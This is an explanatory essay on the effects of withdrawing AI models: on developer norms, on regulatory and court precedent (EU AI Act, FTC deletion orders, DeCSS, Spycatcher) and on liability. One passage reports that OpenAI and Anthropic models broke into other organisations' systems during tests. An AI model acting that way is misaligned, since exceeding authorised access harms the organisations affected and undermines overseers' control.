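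A government-ordered withdrawal reveals little about the developer's convictions, however much the developer loses by it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US Commerce Department barred it from supplying them to foreign nationals (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Commentators disagreed about whether the government was objecting to the models or to the company.

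Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 a little over two weeks later. By then, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, according to the official letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A rival could have concluded that it should fix weaknesses sooner, which would be a norm about safety, or that it should stay on better terms with the administration, which would not.

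### What people infer from court rulings

There is little direct evidence on how developers interpret withdrawals, but psychologists have studied how the public responds to US Supreme Court rulings. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck examined the June 2015 decision in favour of same-sex marriage. They distinguished people's own opinions from perceived norms, meaning what people think others believe.

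ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes an experiment in which more than 1,600 people read articles about the same-sex marriage case before the Supreme Court ruled. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and became more favourable towards it themselves. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the actual ruling. Perceived support rose sharply right after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives, but personal opinions didn't change over the five months of the study, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*.

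If withdrawals worked the same way, a withdrawal could make developers think that their peers disapprove of risky releases without changing any developer's own view. That could be enough to change their behavior, because people often act on what they expect others to think of them. But the effect could be fragile, since a developer that privately sees nothing wrong with a release might go ahead as soon as it expected no criticism.

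Perceived norms don't always follow the authority, however. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2023) examines the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion and went against majority opinion. The researchers surveyed people before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the official decision. Between the leak and the decision, estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among people surveyed repeatedly and by 2.0 points in separate samples. So the perceived norm moved away from the ruling. Personal views on whether abortion should be legal changed little.

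Clark and colleagues argue that people responded to the public reaction as well as to the ruling. They learned from news coverage and widely shared polls that most Americans disagreed with the Court. The Court's perceived legitimacy also fell by about 11 points among Democrats from before the leak to after the decision, while it rose among Republicans.

When a withdrawal provokes an outcry, many developers see what users write about it, but hardly anyone reads the company's internal reasons for pulling the model. A developer watching people rush to copy WizardLM-2 could reasonably have concluded that the community opposed caution, whatever Microsoft had meant to convey.

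Who imposes the change may also matter. Psychologists at McGill University and their colleagues found that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not done so before the federal ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards, Inverse reported, though Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that this backlash later faded. The two groups of states already differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of local consent. But it gives some reason to expect less resistance to a rule that developers adopt together than to one that a regulator or payment company forces on them.

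All these studies measured beliefs or attitudes. The best evidence on whether people also change their behavior comes from medicine.

### A drug that stayed on sale

Bevacizumab, a cancer drug that Genentech sells as Avastin, lost official approval for one use but remained available. In February 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provisionally approved it for some advanced breast cancers because an early trial suggested that it delayed tumour growth. Later results showed only a modest delay and no improvement in survival. An FDA advisory committee voted against the approval in July 2010 and again in June 2011, and the FDA revoked it in November 2011. The drug stayed on the market for certain colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, according to *FDA Revokes Breast Cancer Indication for Avastin (bevacizumab)* (2011). Doctors could therefore still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

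In *How do payers respond to regulatory actions?*, Dusetzina, Ellis and colleagues (2015) analysed insurance claims for about 103,000 patients and found that bevacizumab's share of chemotherapy infusions for breast cancer fell from 31% in July 2010 to 4% in September 2012. Its use for lung cancer was stable over the same period, so a general cause, such as a supply problem or a loss of faith in the manufacturer, is unlikely.

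The revocation itself can't have caused most of the fall in use, because it came late. Conti, Dusetzina and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Emerging Safety and Effectiveness Evidence*, tracked prescriptions by 570 cancer specialists. After the revocation, monthly use for breast cancer was 65% below its level before the first committee meeting. But it already averaged 37% below that level in the six months that began around the meeting, before the FDA announced that it planned to withdraw the approval. More than half of the fall therefore came before the announcement, and the rest continued the same decline.

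Changes in insurance don't seem to explain the fall in use either. Conti and colleagues found no change in Medicare's payment policy, the coverage of two large private insurers or the main treatment guideline. *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* reports that some insurers did stop paying after the June 2011 vote, but much of the decline had happened by then. Dusetzina and colleagues also found that use fell at similar rates among patients with Medicare and those with commercial insurance.

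The remaining possible causes are the trial results and the committee's public judgement of them, which are very hard to separate because the July 2010 meeting presented doctors with both. Conti and colleagues interpret the decline mainly as a response to the evidence. Later research on other cancer drugs has the same difficulty. *Changes in Oncology Medication Use After Withdrawal of Accelerated Approval* (Hwang, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2025) studied drugs that also lost approval for one cancer but remained available. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that doctors used these drugs less after disappointing trials, but that the researchers could not isolate the effect of the regulator's actions. The FDA took between 1 and 47 months to withdraw these approvals, so doctors often had plenty of time to react to the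 trials first.

If an AI developer explained what its tests had found, without publishing instructions for misuse, responsible companies would have a reason to drop their copies that didn't depend on the developer's authority. The FDA's committee reviewed the data in public, and doctors could judge for themselves whether the drug was worth giving. Microsoft published no test results when it deleted WizardLM-2, and Runway gave no safety reason, so other developers had no comparable evidence to judge.

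In one respect, the comparison with bevacizumab makes AI withdrawals look too effective. Doctors gave up the drug because it did little for their patients, so they and the regulator wanted the same thing. Developers and hosts usually withdraw a dangerous model because it is good at a dangerous task, and anyone who wants it for that task will take a published warning as a recommendation. A well-explained withdrawal can at most be expected to influence people who already want to avoid harm, including many of the companies that build products on open models.

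### When the norm favours sharing

The main reason to expect a withdrawal to fail is that many of the people who could support it disagree with it. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models this problem for laws. Each person chooses how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a random partner. People do best when their behaviour is close to both what they prefer and what their partner does. A law sets an upper limit, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and must cut back to the limit.

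The authorities detect few violations on their own, so they depend on reports from violators' partners. A partner who is also breaking the law can't safely report. If the authorities detect a violation on their own with probability *η*, and a share *s* of people obey the law and report violations, a law-breaker's chance of getting caught is *η* + (1 − *η*)*s*. Suppose *η* is 5%. When 90% of people obey and report, the chance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 91%. When only 20% do, it is 24%. The law and the fine are the same in both cases, but breaking the law is much safer in the second. More people therefore break it, reporting falls further, and the law stops being effective.

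A stricter limit makes those who obey behave better, but it also increases the number who break the law, which reduces reporting. Larger fines reduce the number of law-breakers, but those who remain commit more serious violations, because they are the most determined and expect to deal with one another. Suddenly tightening a law in conflict with common practice can therefore backfire. A series of small steps can succeed because each step changes what the next generation regards as normal.

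Acemoglu and Jackson give duelling as an example in the 2014 version of the paper. Louis XIII of France banned it in 1626, and he and his successor, Louis XIV, even executed officers who took part. Officers still fought a reported 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, because duelling was normal among them and few would inform on each other. Acemoglu and Jackson contrast this with smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas, later reached offices, and changed what people considered acceptable as they spread.

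Acemoglu and Jackson's theory of law enforcement fits a host that bans a type of file and relies on users to report new uploads better than it fits a developer that deletes its own model, since the deletion penalizes nobody. They predict that reporting will be weakest where rule-breakers mostly deal with each other, as smugglers do. A forum for uncensored models is much like that. Many people who share open models think that making them available is a service to others. The volunteers who repackage models without safeguards are unlikely to report one another, and the people who download the results are unlikely to report them either. By contrast, a company that buys software from a supplier may well object if it finds a withdrawn model inside the product.

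Civitai's ban on models of real people has some features of a law that conflicts with local norms, since outsiders pressed for it and it covered a whole category at once. Such a conflict could explain the re-uploads to Hugging Face, but strong demand for the models could explain them equally well, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it.

The theory suggests that a host should begin with files that nearly all its users condemn, such as models carrying malware, and get users into the habit of reporting them before it turns to more disputed kinds. But gradual change works better for behaviour that people repeat, like smoking, than for copying a file, which they need to do only once. While the host waits for opinion to shift, people go on downloading the disputed models.

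## How a withdrawal sets precedent for regulators and courts

A developer can't create a binding precedent by withdrawing its own model. In English and American law, a binding precedent is a court's ruling on a point of law that lower courts must follow in later cases. The day after Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, another company could have released an untested model and been in the same legal position as before the deletion.

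Regulators set a looser kind of precedent than courts do, which lawyers call administrative practice. If an agency keeps imposing the same remedy for the same kind of breach, companies come to expect it, and the agency will usually have to explain any decision to treat a similar company differently. A developer's own withdrawal carries less weight than a court ruling or an agency's practice, because it is voluntary and other developers are free to ignore it.

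Voluntary withdrawals can still influence the law. A regulator might cite one to show that withdrawal is practicable, or write it into guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) already lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a developer should take if it finds a model's risks unacceptable. But a voluntary withdrawal can't show what happens when a developer refuses to withdraw a model.

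An order to withdraw a model can set a precedent if the developer challenges it. A court may then have to decide whether the authority that issued the order has jurisdiction over that company and that model, how much evidence of danger it needs, what procedure it must follow, and what it may make the company do. The answers apply to the next model, which may not have leaked yet, even if every copy of the first one survives.

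### The untested power in the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A "request" sounds optional, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

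Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission said its AI Office would continue to rely first on technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers where the discussions proved insufficient. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January. By early December no request to withdraw or recall a model had become public,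 so a first use of that part of Article 93 would raise all four questions at once.

Jurisdiction over the two companies' test incidents is already in dispute. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, say this puts the incidents out of reach. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption is read broadly, the Commission's first chance to act on an open-weight model might come on the day people begin downloading it.

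Article 93 doesn't make clear how much evidence the Commission needs to ask for a model's withdrawal. Before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, roughly a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat this condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission ask for the more drastic step on less evidence. A court might well reject that reading, since EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, but no court has yet had to decide.

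Regulators' procedures take time. A request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. When the Commission seeks a withdrawal, the provider also has procedural rights borrowed from the EU's product-safety rules, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Those rules give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. That wait is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can still switch off afterwards, but people copied WizardLM-2 within hours.

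The first decision by a regulator or court could establish what a recall obliges a developer to do about copies it doesn't control. The developer might have to notify known users and ask hosts to remove mirrors, or deleting its own page might be enough.

The Commission can also avoid all of these questions. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation the same way without a finding that they broke the rules. For a model that people are downloading now, a quick agreement may be much better than a long case. But it would establish little about what the Commission could impose on a developer that offered no commitments.

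*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy groups and their supporters urge the EU to follow its information requests with the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. Christoph thinks the AI Office's first choices will determine how seriously developers take its rules, and cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as evidence. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases under that law, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw it investigating. This is plausible, though Christoph doesn't measure the change.

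### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more experience ordering companies to destroy models. It first did so in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. These orders concern how a company obtained its training data, not whether the model is dangerous.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app. According to the FTC, it told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned the feature on, but activated it automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. In a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra noted that the agency had previously let companies keep technology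 built on wrongly obtained data. He called the new approach "an important course correction", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

The next case shows that a deletion order can have value even if it deletes nothing. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' permission. In March 2022, a federal court approved a settlement that included a $1.5 million penalty and the destruction of any algorithms derived from the data, according to the FTC. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the agency hadn't alleged that the companies had trained any algorithms on the data, and that nobody had identified a model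 to destroy. The deletion clause may have removed nothing, but it still showed other companies that the FTC was prepared to ask for deletion routinely, and the agency did so again in later cases.

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A judge approved the WW order, but the two sides had already agreed on it, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that objected. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, found that no court had yet ruled on model deletion and that no statute specifically provided for it. In practice, such settlements have more influence than their limited legal force suggests. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that privacy lawyers study FTC settlements much as they would study case law, because so little case law exists. Wilf-Townsend reports that private litigants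 and other public authorities have since begun to seek deletion too.

Model deletion could still fail as a remedy the first time a large company fights it. The FTC's usual wording covers any model that originated "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, so a single unlawful photo among a billion could be enough to require deletion. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. FTC officials have defended deletion as a form of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, but disgorgement has to be in proportion to the gains that resulted from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts consider how culpable the company was, who the deletion would harm and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

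The bigger limitation, when copies of a model remain in circulation, is that these companies mostly held their models themselves. In 2023 the FTC went a little further and required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete images they had received from its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms they had developed using those images. Such an order can work when a company knows who received the material, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who downloaded it.

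### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a leading AI service before most regulators had begun to consider doing so. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data.

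The order applied only in Italy and only for a month, but other regulators responded quickly. Two weeks after it was issued, the European Data Protection Board discussed the Italian action and set up a task force on ChatGPT. Europe's data protection authorities might have investigated such a popular service anyway, but the Garante had given them a specific list of legal objections to start from, and OpenAI had shown that it could meet some of them within weeks.

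The Garante had a harder case in January 2025 against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The authority asked two DeepSeek companies what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante rejected this and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's weights stayed on Hugging Face, where anyone in Italy could download them.

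The Garante was mainly worried about personal data reaching DeepSeek, so the remaining copies of the model don't mean the withdrawal failed. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing, which makes a downloaded copy safer than the service for that harm. The order would have been a poor response to a different worry, such as help with cyberattacks. The DeepSeek case is therefore a limited precedent for withdrawing dangerous models. It supports the claim that a European authority can assert power over a foreign AI service, but it does not establish whether that power extends to files that a foreign company has published.

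### Twelve years to withdraw a drug

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how a contested withdrawal can burden a regulator. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under the accelerated procedure it had used for bevacizumab. That procedure lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, provided it then completes a further trial. Results from that trial in 2019 showed that Makena had neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health.

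The FDA proposed to withdraw the approval in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The final order came in April 2023, about four years after the trial failed, which is long enough for a frontier AI model to become obsolete.

The order withdrew only Makena and its approved generics, so other versions of the drug remained possible. Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, had supplied the same active ingredient before Makena existed. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, which represents specialists in high-risk pregnancies, responded by discouraging doctors from prescribing the ingredient in any form, including compounded versions. Its advice could influence a use that the order hadn't stopped, as the evidence on bevacizumab did.

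The dispute also showed that the withdrawal procedure hardly worked. In December 2022, two months after the hearing, the US Congress changed the law on accelerated approval. The FDA can now require a company to have its follow-up trial under way before approval, companies must report on their progress about twice a year, and a shorter procedure has replaced the formal hearing. Makena was a clear example of how long a manufacturer could delay a withdrawal, though Congress was also responding to years of complaints about overdue trials and to the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021. Congress acted before Makena's withdrawal was final. The useful precedent came from the dispute itself, and it would have been worth having even if every pharmacy had kept making its own version of the drug.

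### Whether an order is pointless once copies are out

Courts have often heard the argument that they shouldn't stop someone from publishing what is already available to everyone. They have disagreed about it, mainly because they were protecting different interests.

The closest case to an AI model involved DeCSS, a computer program that removed the encryption from films on DVD. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published it in 1999. Eight film studios sued people who had posted it in the United States, including Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*. When a judge temporarily barred him from posting the program, Corley took it down but linked to other sites that had it. By the time of the trial, DeCSS was available all over the internet.

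In August 2000, in *Universal v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan barred the defendants from posting DeCSS or linking to it. He compared them to someone about to burn a neighbour's pasture, who can't excuse it by pointing to another fire already approaching. He also thought that accepting their argument would encourage anyone who feared an injunction to escape it by persuading enough other people to break the same law first. An appeal court upheld the injunction in 2001. DeCSS remained easy to find, as Kaplan had more or less expected, but the ruling established that supplying such a program was illegal in the appeal court's part of the country, however many others were doing it.

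A California appeal court reached the opposite result about the same program in 2004. The organisation that licensed the DVD encryption had sued Andrew Bunner for revealing a trade secret by posting DeCSS. The court lifted the temporary injunction because so many people had already published the information that it was probably no longer secret. The New York studios' claim didn't depend on secrecy, because it relied on a statute against supplying tools for breaking copy protection.

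English judges had to decide whether newspapers could be stopped from reporting the contents of a book already on sale abroad. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5, wrote the memoir *Spycatcher*, and from 1986 the British government obtained temporary injunctions against newspapers that reported its allegations. In July 1987 the book went on sale in the United States, and travellers brought copies home. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, kept the injunctions in force that month by three votes to two. In October 1988, after a full trial, it refused to make them permanent. Worldwide publication had destroyed the secrecy the injunctions were meant to protect, and the judges saw no further damage in English newspapers repeating the book's contents.

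The newspapers also took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In 1991 the court accepted the injunctions for the period before the American publication but held unanimously that keeping them afterwards had violated freedom of expression. By then the government was mainly trying to protect the security service's reputation, show that it wouldn't tolerate such memoirs and deter other officers from writing them. The court didn't consider those aims sufficient.

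The *Spycatcher* judgment makes it harder to defend a withdrawal solely by the message it sends when copies remain in circulation, because a similar message failed to justify the injunctions in that case. The comparison isn't exact, since the Strasbourg court was protecting newspapers that reported on possible misconduct by the state, and a court might well give less protection to a company supplying a product. But the judgment would still count against an authority that admitted its order would prevent no harm and argued only that it would set an example.

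In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a privacy injunction could still be justified after the story had spread online. PJS, a celebrity, had obtained a temporary injunction to stop a newspaper from reporting on their sex life. Publications in the United States and Scotland then named the people involved, and anyone in England could find the names online. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction as a result, but the Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one. Most of the judges reasoned that privacy law protects people from intrusion as well as from the loss of a secret, and that front-page coverage in England would intrude on PJS and their children again, even if many readers already knew the story. Lord Toulson dissented because he thought the story had spread too widely for the injunction to serve much purpose.

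The answer therefore depends on whether one more source does further harm. A company that wants its weights to be a trade secret again is in much the same position as the organisation that sued Bunner. An authority trying to make cyberattacks harder has a better argument, because a well-run download page helps people who would struggle to find or trust a mirror. It would still have to show how much its order would help. In the invented example at the start, closing the hosted service prevented 4.5 of 10 successful attempts a month, a substantial gain. If copies were so convenient that the order prevented only one success a year, the case would start to resemble *Spycatcher*.

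The film studios also had a statute that plainly forbade supplying programs like DeCSS, whereas few laws so directly forbid supplying dangerous weights. American courts would have to decide how far the constitutional protection of speech covers weights. The appeals court in the DeCSS case accepted that computer code can be speech but allowed the law to restrict what the code did. That ruling helps regulators but doesn't settle the question for weights.

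Export rules usually avoid the argument by exempting published technology. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but its draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. American export law similarly excludes published software. A January 2025 US rule that would have controlled the weights of advanced models also exempted published weights, but the government abandoned the rule that May.

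The exemption makes sense, since a customs authority can't retrieve a file that people abroad have already downloaded. But it has the weakness that worried Kaplan, because a developer that expects controls on its model can escape them by publishing the weights first. If other regulators adopted the same principle for dangerous models, the most widely leaked models would be the best protected from orders.

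### How an order can make later ones harder

If an authority goes to court over a withdrawal and loses, the court's reason matters more for later cases than the loss itself. The authority can still bring better evidence about another model if the court finds too little evidence that this one is dangerous. But if the court finds that the authority has no power over foreign developers or published weights, every company in that position can rely on the ruling until a higher court or a legislature changes it.

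In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photos from the web for a face-search service, and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023, holding that Clearview's activities fell outside the regulator's jurisdiction because its customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. A higher tribunal took the regulator's side two years later. This gave the regulator a stronger precedent than if Clearview had simply paid, but in the meantime other companies with similar customers could cite the first ruling against the regulator.

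An authority choosing its first case about a withdrawn model has reason to prefer one with strong evidence and a developer clearly within its reach. The most alarming model may meet neither condition. Its developer may be abroad or anonymous, and the authority may not want to publish the best evidence of danger. If the authority waits for an easier case, the alarming model stays available in the meantime.

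A ruling that isn't enforced can also do harm. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities fined Clearview between 2022 and 2024, while the company maintained that European law didn't apply to it. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had sent no proof that it was complying with the first order. A developer without offices or assets in Europe could reasonably conclude that it can disregard a European order without serious consequences.

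Recalls of published weights are especially prone to this problem. If an authority orders a developer to eliminate every copy, the first surviving mirror will show that the order has failed, and the developer can truthfully say it had no way to comply. The FTC asked for things it could check. WW and Kurbo had to confirm in a sworn statement that they had destroyed any affected models. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. A regulator could just as easily check compliance with an order to close the official page, notify known customers and send removal requests to named hosts, and the developer could obey it in full even if copies remained in circulation.

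## How a withdrawal changes who is liable for later harm

When an AI model harms someone, the victim can sue for compensation even if no regulator has acted. The claim will usually be for negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care, or for product liability, meaning the product was defective. Product liability is often strict, so a victim can win without showing that anyone was careless.

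A developer can't escape liability for an injury by withdrawing the model afterwards. But a withdrawal changes the facts a court will consider for later injuries. By then the developer plainly knew of a problem, hosts and users may have known too, and any new copies came from someone other than the developer.

### Three injuries

Suppose in January 2027 a company publishes an open-weight model for free and sells access to a hosted version. The model sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a children's medicine. Three clinics run copies on their own computers to answer parents' questions, and at each clinic a child becomes seriously ill after a parent follows the model's advice.

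- The first child falls ill in March. The clinic had downloaded the model from the developer's page. In April the developer closes the hosted service, deletes the files from its page and publishes a notice describing the fault.
- The second child falls ill in June. This clinic had downloaded an unmodified copy from a mirror in May.
- The third child falls ill in September. This clinic used a version that a hobbyist had fine-tuned to stop adding warnings to medical answers.

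In each case the child's lawyers would consider the developer, the host that stored the file and the clinic. They would ask whether each one owed the child a duty of care, whether the model was defective, what each one knew, whether its conduct caused the illness and how much control it had over the copy. The withdrawal mainly affects knowledge and control:

| | March, original download | June, unmodified mirror | September, modified copy |
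|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Perhaps unaware of the fault; controlled the download page | Knew of the fault; couldn't change or disable the copy | Knew of the original fault; had no part in the changes |
| Host | Probably unaware of the fault; could delete the file | Aware if someone had told it; could delete the mirror | Might not recognise a renamed file |
| Clinic | Could check the dose | Could check the dose and find the April notice | Could check the dose, but had to trace the model's origin to find the notice |

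The clinic is the easiest party to hold liable in all three cases. It owes its patients reasonable care, and passing on a dose without checking it is probably negligent wherever the clinic got the model. The June clinic is in a worse position than the March one because it downloaded a model that the developer had already withdrawn for this fault. But a small clinic may be unable to pay for a child's lifelong care, so the lawyers will look closely at a claim against the developer.

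For the March injury, a negligence claim against the developer would depend on whether it tested the model on medical questions before publication and whether it could foresee that clinics would use it for them. For the June injury, the developer can say that it had stopped supplying the model, had warned people and couldn't switch off the mirror. The child's lawyers can reply that the mirror wouldn't have existed if the developer hadn't published the weights in January, and that anyone who publishes weights can expect people to copy them. A court could accept both arguments, and might then find that the developer was careless when it published the model in January but not when it withdrew it in April.

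### Whether an AI model is a product

In the United States, strict liability applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether an AI model is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous kind. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book aren't a product. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

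In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, didn't decide whether the company was liable, and other courts don't have to follow it. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that tracks such cases, listed several more as active in 2026, including *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco.

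The child's lawyers would describe the wrong dose as a design failure, while the developer would compare it to a mistake in the mushroom book. If the developer had published only weights, it could also argue that they differ from the app in *Garcia*, because a file of weights has no screen or buttons and does nothing until somebody runs it with other software. A negligence claim avoids the dispute over whether the model is a product, since a person can be careless with things that aren't products.

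California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail. The law covers the developer, the hobbyist and the clinics, but a host that only stores a file doesn't clearly develop, modify or use AI. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or weren't the only ones at fault. In the June case, the developer could therefore still blame the clinic for missing its notice.

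### Warnings and recalls after release

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998, is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It isn't binding, but many courts follow parts of it. Section 10 covers warnings after a sale, and Section 11 covers recalls.

Under Section 10, a seller or distributor is liable for failing to warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. The test has four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people who need the warning must be identifiable, and it must be reasonable to assume they don't know of the risk. The warning must be able to reach them, and they must be able to act on it. The risk must be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

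The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied the test in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was badly injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. The court predicted that the state's highest court would accept Section 10, and allowed evidence on whether Textron should have warned people after the sale. Textron could easily have found the car's owner, because the owner was a Textron dealer that used to ask the company for replacement decals.

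The developer in the example meets the first condition by April, and the last is easy to meet when a warning takes little effort and the danger is an overdose. Finding the users is harder. If people had to register before downloading, the developer has a list and should write to everyone on it. If they downloaded the model anonymously, it may only be able to post a public notice. Developers who keep track of their users therefore have to do more under this rule, which is a slight drawback in a safety rule. Even a full list would not have included the June clinic, which got the model from a mirror.

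The developer could help such users find the warning by removing the files but leaving the page up. Many mirrors link back to the original page, and if the developer deletes it, someone who follows the link learns only that the model is gone.

Section 11 imposes a much narrower duty on sellers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall or the seller has voluntarily undertaken one, and in either case only if the seller acts unreasonably in carrying it out. The Restatement warns that manufacturers would face incalculable costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older versions. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, lists decisions from dozens of states that refuse to recognise a general duty to recall.

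California law is less settled than Bexis suggests. Under the state's standard jury instructions, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a jury can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product after learning of a danger, if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. In one case cited there, a court held that a jury could find a manufacturer negligent even though it had told owners about a safety problem and offered to fix it for $500. Bexis relies on a 1993 California ruling about a medicine whose risk the FDA was already managing through warnings. Few models have a regulator supervising them that closely, so the jury instruction may be the better guide to how a California court would treat an AI model.

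In most states, then, the developer had no duty to retrieve the copies people held in April. It could create one by undertaking a recall. Closing a service and deleting a page probably don't count as a recall, but if the company had announced in its April notice that it was "recalling all copies", a court could ask whether it did so with reasonable care. The company would be safer promising only what it can do.

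### Whether a jury can hear about the withdrawal

A jury that learns the developer withdrew the model may well conclude that something was wrong with it. American courts limit this inference through Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers steps that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use such a step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The committee notes in *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) give two reasons for the rule. Someone who makes a thing safer after an accident isn't necessarily admitting fault, and the law shouldn't discourage people from doing so.

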